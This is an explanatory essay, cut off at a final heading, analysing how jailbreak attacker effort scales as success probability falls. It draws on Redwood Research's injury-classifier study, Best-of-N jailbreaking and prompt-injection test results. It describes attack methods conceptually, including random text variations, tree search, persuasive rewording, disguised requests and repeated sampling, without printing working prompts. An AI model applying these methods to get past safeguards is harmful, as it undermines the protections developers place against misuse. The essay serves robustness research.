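# How attacker effort grows as jailbreak success probability falls

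## What is the claim, and how are success probability and effort measured?

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce something its developer has tried to prevent, such as working malware. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in a 2026 post on Claude Fable 5 that its cybersecurity classifiers pass only requests that look very clearly safe. They therefore block many harmless requests too, and Anthropic accepts this "safety margin" so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A classifier that screens outputs can also stop an answer partway through, according to an Anthropic text that Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog.

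These barriers stop most attempts. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of plain, one-message harmful requests. Deliberate attacks succeed more often but still usually fail. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, and every type of attack failed more than nine times in ten. An attacker still has a small chance of success and is free to try again. The dispute is over how much more work the attacker must do when the developer reduces that chance further.

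### Kirchner's claim

The researcher Jan Kirchner wrote that "exponentially better defenses only require linearly better offense" in a LessWrong comment about the essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025). According to Kirchner, the essay treats the AI assistant as a character. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and ask it to predict the words of a kind of helpful AI that no text had yet described, so the character starts out thinly specified.

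Kirchner thought the essay underrated post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He took nostalgebraist to be relying partly on how easily a jailbreak makes the assistant break character. Kirchner was unsure how easy this is, but granted that a motivated person can do it with moderate effort. He then added the line about offence and defence as an aside. His point seems to be that we can infer little from that moderate effort about how deep the training went, since a far stronger defence would have required only slightly more effort from the attacker.

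In a follow-up, he explained that the defender has to prepare for every possible attack, while the attacker can take the defence as given and needs to find only one attack that works. (He typed "defender" for both sides, an obvious slip.) He wrote that "in many cases" this leads to an exponential-linear relationship, and he pointed to a paper from Redwood Research. As he remembered it, cutting the probability of randomly generating a jailbreak by a factor of ten added only a constant amount to the time contractors took to find one. The paper appears to be Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Its contractors took about twice as long to break a retrained classifier, but the classifier's miss rate on random text stayed at two or three in 2,447, which does not fit his description well. He also mentioned some theory of his own that he called "quite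 messy". When a reader objected that tank armour does not work this way, he agreed that the rule does not always hold.

The asymmetry he describes is real, but it does not by itself make attacker effort grow logarithmically. A combination lock is also a fixed defence, and a thief also needs only one combination that works. Yet with a million combinations, the thief will try half a million on average, and each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. Jailbreaks must have some further property if an extra digit's worth of defence adds only a fixed amount of time to the attack.

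Put exactly, the claim concerns two quantities. One is p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, where an attempt means one input sent to the model together with the response it draws. The other is the attacker's search effort, E. A defence that gets exponentially better takes p from one in ten to one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and an offence that gets linearly better adds the same amount to E at every step:

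E = E₀ + c × log₁₀(1/p)

Here E₀ is the starting effort and c is the effort added by each tenfold reduction in success probability. If c were five hours, making success ten thousand times rarer would add twenty hours to the attacker's work. Both p and E must be defined precisely before anyone can test this claim.

### Success probability depends on who is trying

The jailbreak success probability p varies for the same model, depending on who is prompting it and how. People asking about recipes and tax forms will almost never get a forbidden answer. A program that shuffles the wording of one forbidden request may occasionally get one, and a specialist who broke the previous version of the model will succeed more often than the program.

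In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue formally that an attack success probability is defined only once someone has stated a threat model: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker draws from, and what the attacker knows and may do. In the notation used here, D is the distribution of attempts, and q(x) is the chance that the model's response to input x counts as a success. The attack success probability p is the average of q(x) over inputs drawn from D, so changing D can change p even when the model stays the same.

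Franco measured how much attacker effort grows as success probability falls. He used the same 7,826 harmful requests throughout and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Some attacks put the request into a fixed disguise, such as an encoding or a role-play frame. Others reworded it once to make it more persuasive. In the most elaborate attacks, an attacker model generated a tree of candidate prompts and used the target's replies to decide which branches to keep.

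| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | 4.7-fold |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.1-fold |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 1.7-fold |

Against Opus 4.8, persuasion worked almost eighteen times as often as a fixed disguise. The last column matters more for Kirchner's claim, which is about what happens when p falls by some factor. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 cut success about sevenfold for persuasion but less than twofold for tree search, so a claim like "the defence got ten times better" is incomplete unless it names the attack method. Franco counts a whole tree search as one attempt, although it can contain many inputs, so the tree-search figures overstate p for a single input.

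Even with D fixed, the average p doesn't show how success varies across inputs. If p is one in a thousand, every input in the distribution might work once in a thousand tries, or one input in a thousand might work every time. The second case is much worse for the defender, because an attacker who finds that input can reuse it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured q(x) for individual queries by sampling many responses to each or by reading probabilities directly from the model. Many queries that appeared to fail had a small chance of working, often below 1%, and the few queries with the highest q(x) accounted for much of the total risk.

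### Attack success rate is a different number

Papers on jailbreaks seldom report p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of a set of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds, and the attack may have had one attempt at each request or hundreds. ASR at N is the share after N attempts per request, so it rises with N even when p does not change. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attempt that works 1% of the time, for which the chance of at least one success in 90 independent attempts is about 60%.

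Leaving out N, the number of tries per request, can change which attack looks stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The first method drew 392 responses per request and needed only one to succeed, while the older one drew a single response. With 392 tries, a request with a p of 1% would succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the gap is very weak evidence about which method is better on a single try.

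Other choices also affect the measured ASR. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that ASR can drop sharply when a prompt has to succeed repeatedly before it counts, because the stricter rule removes prompts that got through by luck. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that, for attacks with adjustable settings, ASR was 18 to 33 percentage points lower with the best single setting than with all the settings together. The way responses are judged matters too. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and recorded a 96.0% success rate when they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase, but the rate was 2.7% when an evaluator checked whether the response answered the request. Many of the responses counted as successes against one model had only translated the request back into English. Franco uses "ASR" for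 successes divided by attempts, which for his one-shot attacks is close to what this discussion calls p.

### Effort in what unit, and towards what goal?

Researchers measure search effort in attempts, hours, money or computing operations, and there is no fixed way to convert one into another. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, one attack ran 250 optimisation steps with a batch of 512 candidates, then submitted one response per request for scoring. Another repeatedly reworded the request and could draw up to 25 responses from the target. The first attack seems to take little effort when measured in scored responses, but it almost certainly takes a lot when measured in computing operations. In practice, money can be the deciding measure, as when Franco gave up one planned campaign against the newer Claude Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

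The choice of unit can change which law appears to hold. Suppose a tenfold cut in p forces an attacker to make ten times as many attempts, but a script makes them overnight. Effort measured in attempts rises tenfold, and the computing bill rises with it, but the attacker's working time barely changes. Someone who logged only working hours would conclude that the stronger defence added almost no effort.

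Search effort here means the effort spent by the first person to find a jailbreak. Anyone who reads about it afterwards needs almost no effort to use it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks has a separate score for this, called discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

Finally, the attacker may want one answer or many. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, measures the hours its testers need to find one. The range of requests the method must work on varies. In the Anthropic exercise that Willison quotes, a method counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list.

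The same model can look vulnerable or robust depending on which of the two goals is measured. Franco's automated attacks drew 620 confirmed harmful responses from Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 statement about access to the model that testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, because a 5% success rate on separate requests, each with its own search, does not mean that a single method works on all of them. An attacker whose plan has many steps may need such a method.

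### Four candidate laws

Once the distribution behind p, the unit of effort and the goal are fixed, E could follow one of four broad patterns as p falls.

- **Inverse law:** E = a/p. A tenfold cut in p multiplies effort by ten.
- **Power law:** E = b × (1/p)ᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. A tenfold cut multiplies effort by 10ᵏ, which is about 3.2 when k is one half.
- **Logarithmic law:** E = c × log₁₀(1/p), with or without a starting cost. A tenfold cut adds c. This is Kirchner's claim.
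- **No feasible effort:** nothing the attacker can send will work, or the cheapest attack that would work costs more than the attacker can spend.

The table below counts effort in attempts. Its illustrative constants are a = 1, b = 10 with k = ½, and c = 50 with no starting effort. With these values, all three laws give the same effort when p = 0.01.

| p | Inverse law | Power law (k = ½) | Logarithmic law |
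|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 |

If each attempt costs one cent, the bottom row comes to $10,000, $100 and $3. Making jailbreaks ten thousand times rarer therefore achieves a great deal in the first case but very little in the last.

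An attacker who draws independent attempts from the same distribution that defines p, and learns nothing along the way, needs 1/p attempts on average, which is the inverse law. The logarithmic law can hold only if the attacker searches more efficiently than by repeating the sampling that produced p. Kirchner's version has this form, since it takes p from random generation and effort from people who were actively looking for a failure.

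Distinguishing a power law from a logarithmic law requires measurements over a wide range of success probabilities p. Suppose a tenfold cut in p doubles the attacker's hours. A power law with an exponent k of about 0.3 fits that result, and so does a logarithmic law with a fixed starting effort. After four tenfold cuts, the power law predicts sixteen times the original hours and the logarithmic law predicts five times. A study that compares one defence before and after a single improvement doesn't cover enough of that range to distinguish them.

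Graphs of attacker effort can also be misread, because researchers often put the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on that axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 1,000 looks as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Jones and colleagues, for instance, forecast risk by extending a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. Along such a line, each equal gain requires multiplying the number of attempts by a constant factor, not adding a constant number. When p is on a logarithmic axis, the logarithmic law gives a straight line only if effort is on an ordinary axis, where 100, 150 and 200 attempts are evenly spaced. If effort is also on a logarithmic axis, the inverse and power laws give straight lines, while Kirchner's law curves and flattens.

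## What did the Redwood Research study of 2022 measure?

To support the logarithmic claim, Kirchner cited an experiment that Ziegler and colleagues ran at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. They measured how often their system failed on random text and how long contractors took to break it. One change to the system made random failures rarer and a different change slowed the contractors down, so nobody can work out from the results how attack time depends on the random failure rate.

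### A filter for injuries in stories

The researchers were practising for AI systems so powerful that a single bad action could be a catastrophe, so they tried to build a system that never made a particular kind of mistake. They needed a mistake that ordinary people could recognise, and chose injuries in fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, which was not supposed to introduce a new injury to any person or animal. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

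The generator, the model that wrote the sentences, had learned its style from fan fiction. The researchers left it unchanged and trained a second, much smaller model as a classifier, with 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The classifier scored each snippet, meaning the three sentences plus the new one, for how likely the new sentence was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator wrote another, up to a hundred times.

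The researchers set this threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. It was between 0.17% and 0.21%, depending on the classifier, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave a chance of roughly one in 500 or more of containing an injury. It also discarded about a quarter of all harmless sentences. Human judges comparing filtered with unfiltered stories barely noticed, because the generator could always write something else, but users would notice if a chatbot refused a quarter of their harmless questions.

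The researchers trained a baseline classifier on ordinary labelled snippets, then ran three rounds of adversarial training. After each round, they trained a new classifier on data that included the attacks they had collected. In the first round, paid contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand that described an injury but got a low score. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successes and people checked the results, which produced another 12,514 snippets. In the third, the contractors produced 4,904 more by disguising the injury in existing snippets, using a rewriting tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers kept the total amount of training data the same, so a later classifier could not do better just by having seen more examples.

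Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that contractors could see the classifier's exact score as they worked. They could therefore tell whether a change had brought them closer to a successful attack, even when the snippet still failed, which made this a very favourable form of guided search. In one logged attack, the score fell from 67% to 27% after eight minutes, 6.6% after fifteen and 0.2% after twenty-three, with a couple of setbacks along the way.

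### Misses on random text, and minutes per attack

The researchers measured random failures on 100,033 new snippets from the generator, which they did not select for violence. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled disagreements. They found a new injury in 2,447 snippets, about 2.4%. The baseline classifier missed two of these at its strict threshold. The classifier from the first round of adversarial training missed three, and the two later ones missed two each.

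The researchers also estimated how often an injury would get through the complete system. This is a slightly different measure, because some story openings make an injury very likely. After such an opening, the generator may need twenty tries before the classifier accepts a sentence, and the classifier could miss an injury on each try. The researchers gave those openings more weight and estimated a rate between 0.0022% and 0.0049%, or roughly one sentence in 45,000 to one in 20,000.

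For the timed test, contractors used the rewriting tool against all four classifiers over fourteen days. Each contractor got a different classifier each day, in random order, without knowing which one it was. The researchers divided the total time contractors were clocked in by the number of successful rewrites. A rewrite was successful only if other people agreed that it still contained an injury. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the baseline and final classifiers both with and without the tool.

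| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 random injuries | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Minutes per success with the tool (95% interval) | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes per success without the tool (95% interval) | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time an attack took with the tool and slightly more than doubled it without. For attacks without the tool, Ziegler and colleagues' abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, reports a "tripling", but the abstract in the paper itself reports a doubling. The measured time rose from 20 to 44 minutes, which supports the doubling, although the interval around the second figure is wide.

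The tool-assisted timed test and the random-text test used the same threshold, so their results apply to the same defence. According to an appendix to the paper, contractors in the timed test had to get the score below the strict threshold that the system used to reject sentences. Their screens showed a target of 5%, but only because the researchers had rescaled the scores to keep the interface familiar. When contractors were collecting attacks for training, the target had been a true 5%, which was far more lenient. At the strict threshold, the classifier missed two random injuries in 2,447, and a contractor got an attack past it every 13 minutes.

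### Why this does not test the logarithmic claim

Testing the logarithmic claim requires measuring how effort changes as the success probability p falls. In the Redwood study, effort doubled between the baseline and the final classifier, but the random failure rate hardly changed, with two misses for each classifier.

A severalfold change in the true rate might not show up in counts that small. But the researchers also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where each missed many more injuries and a difference would have been easier to see, and again found no meaningful difference. Ziegler told Filan that adversarial training "didn't improve reliability on the normal distribution at all", which in hindsight did not surprise him much.

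The logarithmic, inverse and power laws all make effort depend on p alone, so if p is the random failure rate and it stayed the same, they imply no extra effort. The contractors nevertheless needed 13 more minutes with the tool and 24 more without it, so something other than a lower random failure rate slowed them down.

The likely cause is that adversarial training taught the classifier about the kinds of text contractors explored, which random stories almost never contain. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the Redwood researchers wrote that they also suspected much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of text that contractors had rewritten and becoming more likely to flag it. If so, an attacker with a different style might have found the final classifier no harder to beat than the baseline.

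The study reports a large fall in random failures. Without a filter, 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained a new injury. With one, the figure was 0.002% to 0.003%, about a thousandfold lower. Nearly all of that drop came from filtering the generator's output with the baseline classifier at a very strict threshold, before any adversarial training. Both attack timings were measured after the drop.

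The 13-minute rise in tool-assisted time came from adversarial training, and the thousandfold drop came from filtering, so the two figures can't be combined to test the logarithmic claim. Combining them would seem to confirm it. A thousandfold drop is three tenfold cuts, and dividing 13 minutes by three gives a little over four minutes per cut, which looks like the constant increase expected under the claim.

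Even with the timing of the baseline classifier, there are only two data points, which is too few to tell the candidate laws apart. With the strict filter, getting a description of an injury past the system takes 13 minutes. The other point is an assumption that the effort is close to zero with no filter, since anyone can then succeed just by writing such a description.

A proper test would have timed contractors against one classifier as its threshold was tightened in steps. The researchers calculated miss rates at twenty thresholds between 0.01% and 10%, but there are no matching times. The closest figures come from the collection of training data, when contractors only had to get below 5%. They took 13 minutes per example at first, and 22 after the researchers retrained the classifier. These figures can't show how long one classifier would take to beat at two thresholds, because the contractors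 faced different classifiers from the ones in the timed test and were still getting better at writing snippets that counted as injuries.

Such a test would also quickly become impractical at the strict end. Catching two or three misses took more than 100,000 snippets, each labelled at least twice. If the failure rate had fallen another tenfold, the researchers would have needed about a million snippets to catch as many. Once the random failure rate is low, it takes much more work to measure than the other quantity.

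The study also differs from Kirchner's description in *Nostalgebraist’s new essay on… many things*, which was about randomly generated jailbreaks. The study's random failures were ordinary story sentences that happened to contain an injury the classifier missed. They were not jailbreaks, since nobody was attacking. The contractors wrote or edited the whole snippet themselves, including the sentence the generator would normally have supplied, so they only had to fool the classifier, not coax an injury out of the generator. Even a large change in the rate of random failures would therefore have described a different distribution of attempts from the contractors'.

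### How readers joined the two numbers

A commenter on LessWrong had made the same comparison before Kirchner, soon after the researchers announced the work in May 2022. He wrote that the work had cut the share of misclassified random samples by about three orders of magnitude but had only doubled the effort of finding a counterexample. He took this as a sign that the techniques had not made the classifier much more robust. Another reader concluded more generally from the same numbers that a huge improvement on ordinary inputs makes little difference on adversarial ones.

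Other readers tried to explain the three orders of magnitude. One thought they were the difference between finding a failure by random sampling and by searching with tools. Another attributed them to filtering, which had cut the failure rate from 2.4% to 0.002%. The second explanation fits the first commenter's wording, but it makes his comparison invalid, because the doubling came from adversarial training rather than filtering. Kirchner may have taken the pairing from this discussion or arrived at it on his own.

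The confusion was easy to fall into because the announcement did contain another factor of a thousand, which was roughly how much cheaper it was to find a failure by directed search than by sampling. The researchers estimated that, at a failure rate of 0.003%, someone would have to sample and label about 30,000 sentences, at a cost of about $10,000, to find one that the baseline classifier had wrongly let through. A contractor with the rewriting tool found one every 13 minutes, for about $8.

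A reader objected that the tool did not account for the whole saving, because contractors without it would also do far better than random sampling. The researchers agreed. Without the tool, a success against the baseline classifier took contractors about 20 minutes, which cost about $12 at the same wage. The tool accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of the thousandfold saving, and the remaining factor of roughly 800 comes from having a person search deliberately.

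The objection matters less when the estimate is used to compare blind sampling with guided search, which is the comparison relevant to jailbreaks. But the two methods find different failures. Random sampling finds ones that the generator would really produce, while contractors were free to write sentences that it almost never would. Ziegler gave Filan two reasons for allowing this: a rule against such sentences would have confused the contractors and slowed them down, and a future AI system trying to sneak something past its filter would not limit itself to its usual sentences. That is a sensible way to set up a stress test, but it means that some of the factor of 800 comes from the contractors having a larger space to search.

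The early estimates of the tool's value were also unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues first tested it informally with a single contractor, who produced a success every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it. That suggested a tenfold speed-up, but a later comparison with more contractors put it at between one and a half and two times. A change that large is a reason to be cautious about inferring a law of attacker effort from timings of a few people.

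### What the contractors' successes looked like

Most of the injuries that got past the classifiers in the timed test were mild or described indirectly. In a typical snippet that got past the final classifier, one character compliments another on how easy she made something look yesterday, and the reader has to infer from earlier sentences that she cut somebody's throat. The people checking these snippets often found them hard to judge, and disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial snippets but only 0.4% of the random ones. A mix-up with the labelling company had removed the "Unsure" option, so checkers had to answer yes or no, and they recorded many borderline cases as injuries.

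Redwood Research did not blame the contractors, who were instructed to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely recognisable. Many contractors also found simple tactics and reused them. The 13 and 26 minutes are therefore averages over repeated successes, often achieved with a trick the contractor already knew. Finding the first success could have taken more effort.

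A stricter definition of success would have changed the times, but nobody measured by how much across a group of people, and there are only two isolated cases. The paper's appendix describes a researcher who spent about an hour using the tool to write a snippet in which a character's heart explodes and he dies on the spot. After publication, one of the team took around 40 minutes to write a similar snippet in which the man's eyes explode. The classifier gave this second snippet a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, well below the strict threshold, so the complete system would have let it through.

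The two successes came from researchers who knew the system, and two are too few to establish an average. They do show that the classifier's failures were not limited to ambiguous text. The misses found by random sampling had left that possibility open, because most of them were ambiguous. In one of the final classifier's two misses, a character remarked that another had not looked so good last time, which might mean he had been wounded or drunk.

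Redwood Research also reported that the classifiers had never properly learned the attacks they trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 50% instead of the strict one, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although people had labelled most of the rewrites in the training set as injuries. The researchers attributed this to using small models and only about 6,000 adversarial examples. The doubling of attack time is therefore the effect of a modest and partly failed round of adversarial training, and a bigger model trained on more data might have taken much longer to attack.

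Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing", since the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability. In the follow-up post, the researchers called the tone of their announcement "too positive" and said they regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". They wrote that poor choices in their own training process could explain the weak results and that a better-run project might do better, so they did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work.

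### A rare failure can still be quick to find

The study still shows a large gap between its two measurements. When nobody was trying to make it fail, the final classifier let through about one injurious sentence in 45,000. A paid contractor using a tool found one every 26 minutes. At the prices in the announcement, finding a failure by random sampling would have cost around $15,000, against about $16 for a contractor's time. Someone who looked only at the random failure rate would have badly misjudged how long the filter could withstand an attack.

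The gap can be narrower for other systems, or vanish. Filan quotes a thought experiment from the paper about a model that misbehaves only when a scrambling function, applied to its input, gives a binary number starting with 80 zeros. Random inputs would trigger it about once in 10²⁴ tries. Deliberate search would hardly help, because the function is designed so that a near miss looks no different from any other miss. The injury classifier was near the opposite extreme, since contractors could watch the score fall from one edit to the next. An attacker facing a deployed chatbot, which shows no score, may have far less to go on.

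## How many attempts does blind repetition need?

The simplest attacker sees no score and learns nothing from a refusal. If the model refuses a request, they send it again or try a random variation of it. This is blind sampling, and a short calculation gives the number of attempts it needs.

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

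1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is small, (1 − p)ᴺ is very close to e⁻ᵖᴺ, which reaches one half when pN is about 0.69. The attacker therefore needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success. The mean number of attempts, m, is higher. The attacker always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, must start again, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

| p | Attempts for an even chance | Mean attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
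|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Each tenfold cut in p multiplies every figure by ten. This is the inverse law, so Kirchner's claim is false for an attacker who only repeats. Past failures don't bring this attacker any closer to success. If p is one in 10,000, someone who has already failed 5,000 times still needs another 10,000 attempts on average.

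The calculation applies only if responses to the same request vary by chance. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so repeating a refused request usually produces the same refusal.

Plain repetition can work surprisingly well at ordinary sampling temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small, old model from Meta, and none succeeded on a single try. They then repeated each request 100 times with the same wording. When a language model judged the answers, 25 of the 50 requests had succeeded at least once. A cruder check, based on stock refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes.

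Part of that gap comes from the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that is accurate enough for single attempts can therefore be useless for long runs. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful jailbreaks, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake over 100 harmless responses.

Even the figure of 25 is hard to turn into a value of p. If all 50 requests were equally difficult, p would be about 0.7%, and another 100 attempts would break about half of the rest. But half the requests might have a p of 5% and the others practically zero, and then another 100 attempts would achieve nothing.

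### Three unequal requests

ASR averages over many requests, and its curve looks quite different from the curve for a single request. For example, three requests might have success probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

| Attempts at each request | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average | If all three had p = 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 31% |
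| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 100% |

On a single attempt, the three unequal requests have the same average success rate as three equal ones with a p of 3.7%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken all three equal requests, but on average fewer than two of the unequal ones. The attacker breaks the easy request early and uses the remaining attempts on harder ones, so the average success rate rises by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Each column still follows 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

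Applying the 1/p rule to the average p also gives too low an estimate. The average p is 3.7%, which implies 27 attempts, but the three mean waits are 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, which average 370.

Current models show the same unevenness. Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios, but would have done so in all 40 if they had been equally hard. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with about 27 if they had been equally hard.

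Results were even more lopsided in a set of 14 computer-use scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of its attempts against Opus 5, or about 15 successes in 200 attempts at one scenario and none in 2,600 attempts at the other 13. The attacker was a trained system that could refine its attacks, so its attempts weren't strictly independent. But learning from earlier attempts should have helped it break more scenarios than blind repetition would, and it broke only one.

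The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older benchmark result for Claude Opus 4.5, in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The observed rate was therefore slightly lower than expected at ten attempts and much lower at a hundred.

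### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Much of the research on blind repetition starts from an experiment in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests, and made small random changes to the letters and capitals. They sent up to 10,000 variations of each request and stopped at the first success. A language model graded the responses, and the researchers checked every flagged response by hand. A response counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if the answer was incomplete.

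The best-known result is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models. Making each request once, in plain form, worked for one of the 159 requests (0.6%). Trying up to 100 variations of each request worked for 41%, and trying up to 10,000 worked for 78%, so the last 9,900 variations added only 37 percentage points.

The jump from 0.6% to 78% reflects both more attempts and varied text. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent the unchanged requests 500 times. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 variations succeeded for 68% of requests, three and a half times the rate for 500 identical copies. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, they succeeded for 56%, 22 times the rate for copies. Random variation therefore raised p for many requests by drawing attempts from a different distribution.

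The attack also worked at temperature zero, because the variations supplied enough randomness themselves. At that setting, the success rate of text attacks fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the results for most models:

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants for a given model and type of input. When ASR is close to 100%, the left side almost equals the share of requests still unbroken, so under the formula that share falls roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. If the same curve continued, reaching 90% would take roughly 220,000 attempts per request.

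The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate after 10,000, or after 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. That is accurate enough to be useful to a developer who can't do the full run, but the forecasts were consistently too low where the final success rate was high.

A variation that has worked once doesn't work reliably when the attacker sends it again. Hughes and colleagues put the chance of a second success at about 20% overall in their introduction, and at 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio in their detailed results. Still, a prompt that works 20% of the time needs only five attempts on average to succeed again. If finding it took a thousand attempts, nearly all of the effort went into the first success.

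The experiment also supports the idea that each request has its own difficulty. When the researchers ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings were similar across most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Where the power law comes from

The formula of Hughes and colleagues is a power law, but for a single request the chance of continued failure, (1 − p)ᴺ, falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that each request followed an exponential curve, with the power law appearing only in the average across requests.

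After N attempts, the attacker has probably broken the requests whose p is well above 1/N and probably not those whose p is well below it. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to xᵇ, then the unbroken share is roughly proportional to (1/N)ᵇ = N⁻ᵇ, which is a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved this in both directions. If the density of p near zero behaves like pᵇ⁻¹, the unbroken share eventually falls as N⁻ᵇ, and under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can arise only from such a density. The rest of the distribution affects how the curve begins but not the exponent. This also explained an exception in the Best-of-N results. The curve for Llama 3 8B, another small model from Meta, fell faster than any power law. The attack had broken every request to that model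 within the budget, so there was no tail of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the average decline.

The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, makes the calculation exact. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a small α piles up requests near zero. To find the unbroken share after N attempts, we average (1 − p)ᴺ over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᴺ just replaces β with β + N, so the answer is a ratio of two standard integrals:

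Unbroken share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C × N⁻ᵅ

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). The approximation holds for large N. α takes the place of b in the earlier formula.

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, attempts succeed one time in ten on average. If all requests were equally hard, practically all of them would be broken within 100 attempts. Under the Beta distribution, about 20% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 6.5% after 1,000 and 2.1% after 10,000. The mean number of attempts needed across all requests is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, because the hardest requests dominate the mean.

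It is less clear why real requests are spread out this way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who compile benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to write about striking patterns. If they are right, the exponent depends on the chosen requests as much as on the model, and a different list could give a different exponent for the same model.

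### Forecasting from 100 attempts

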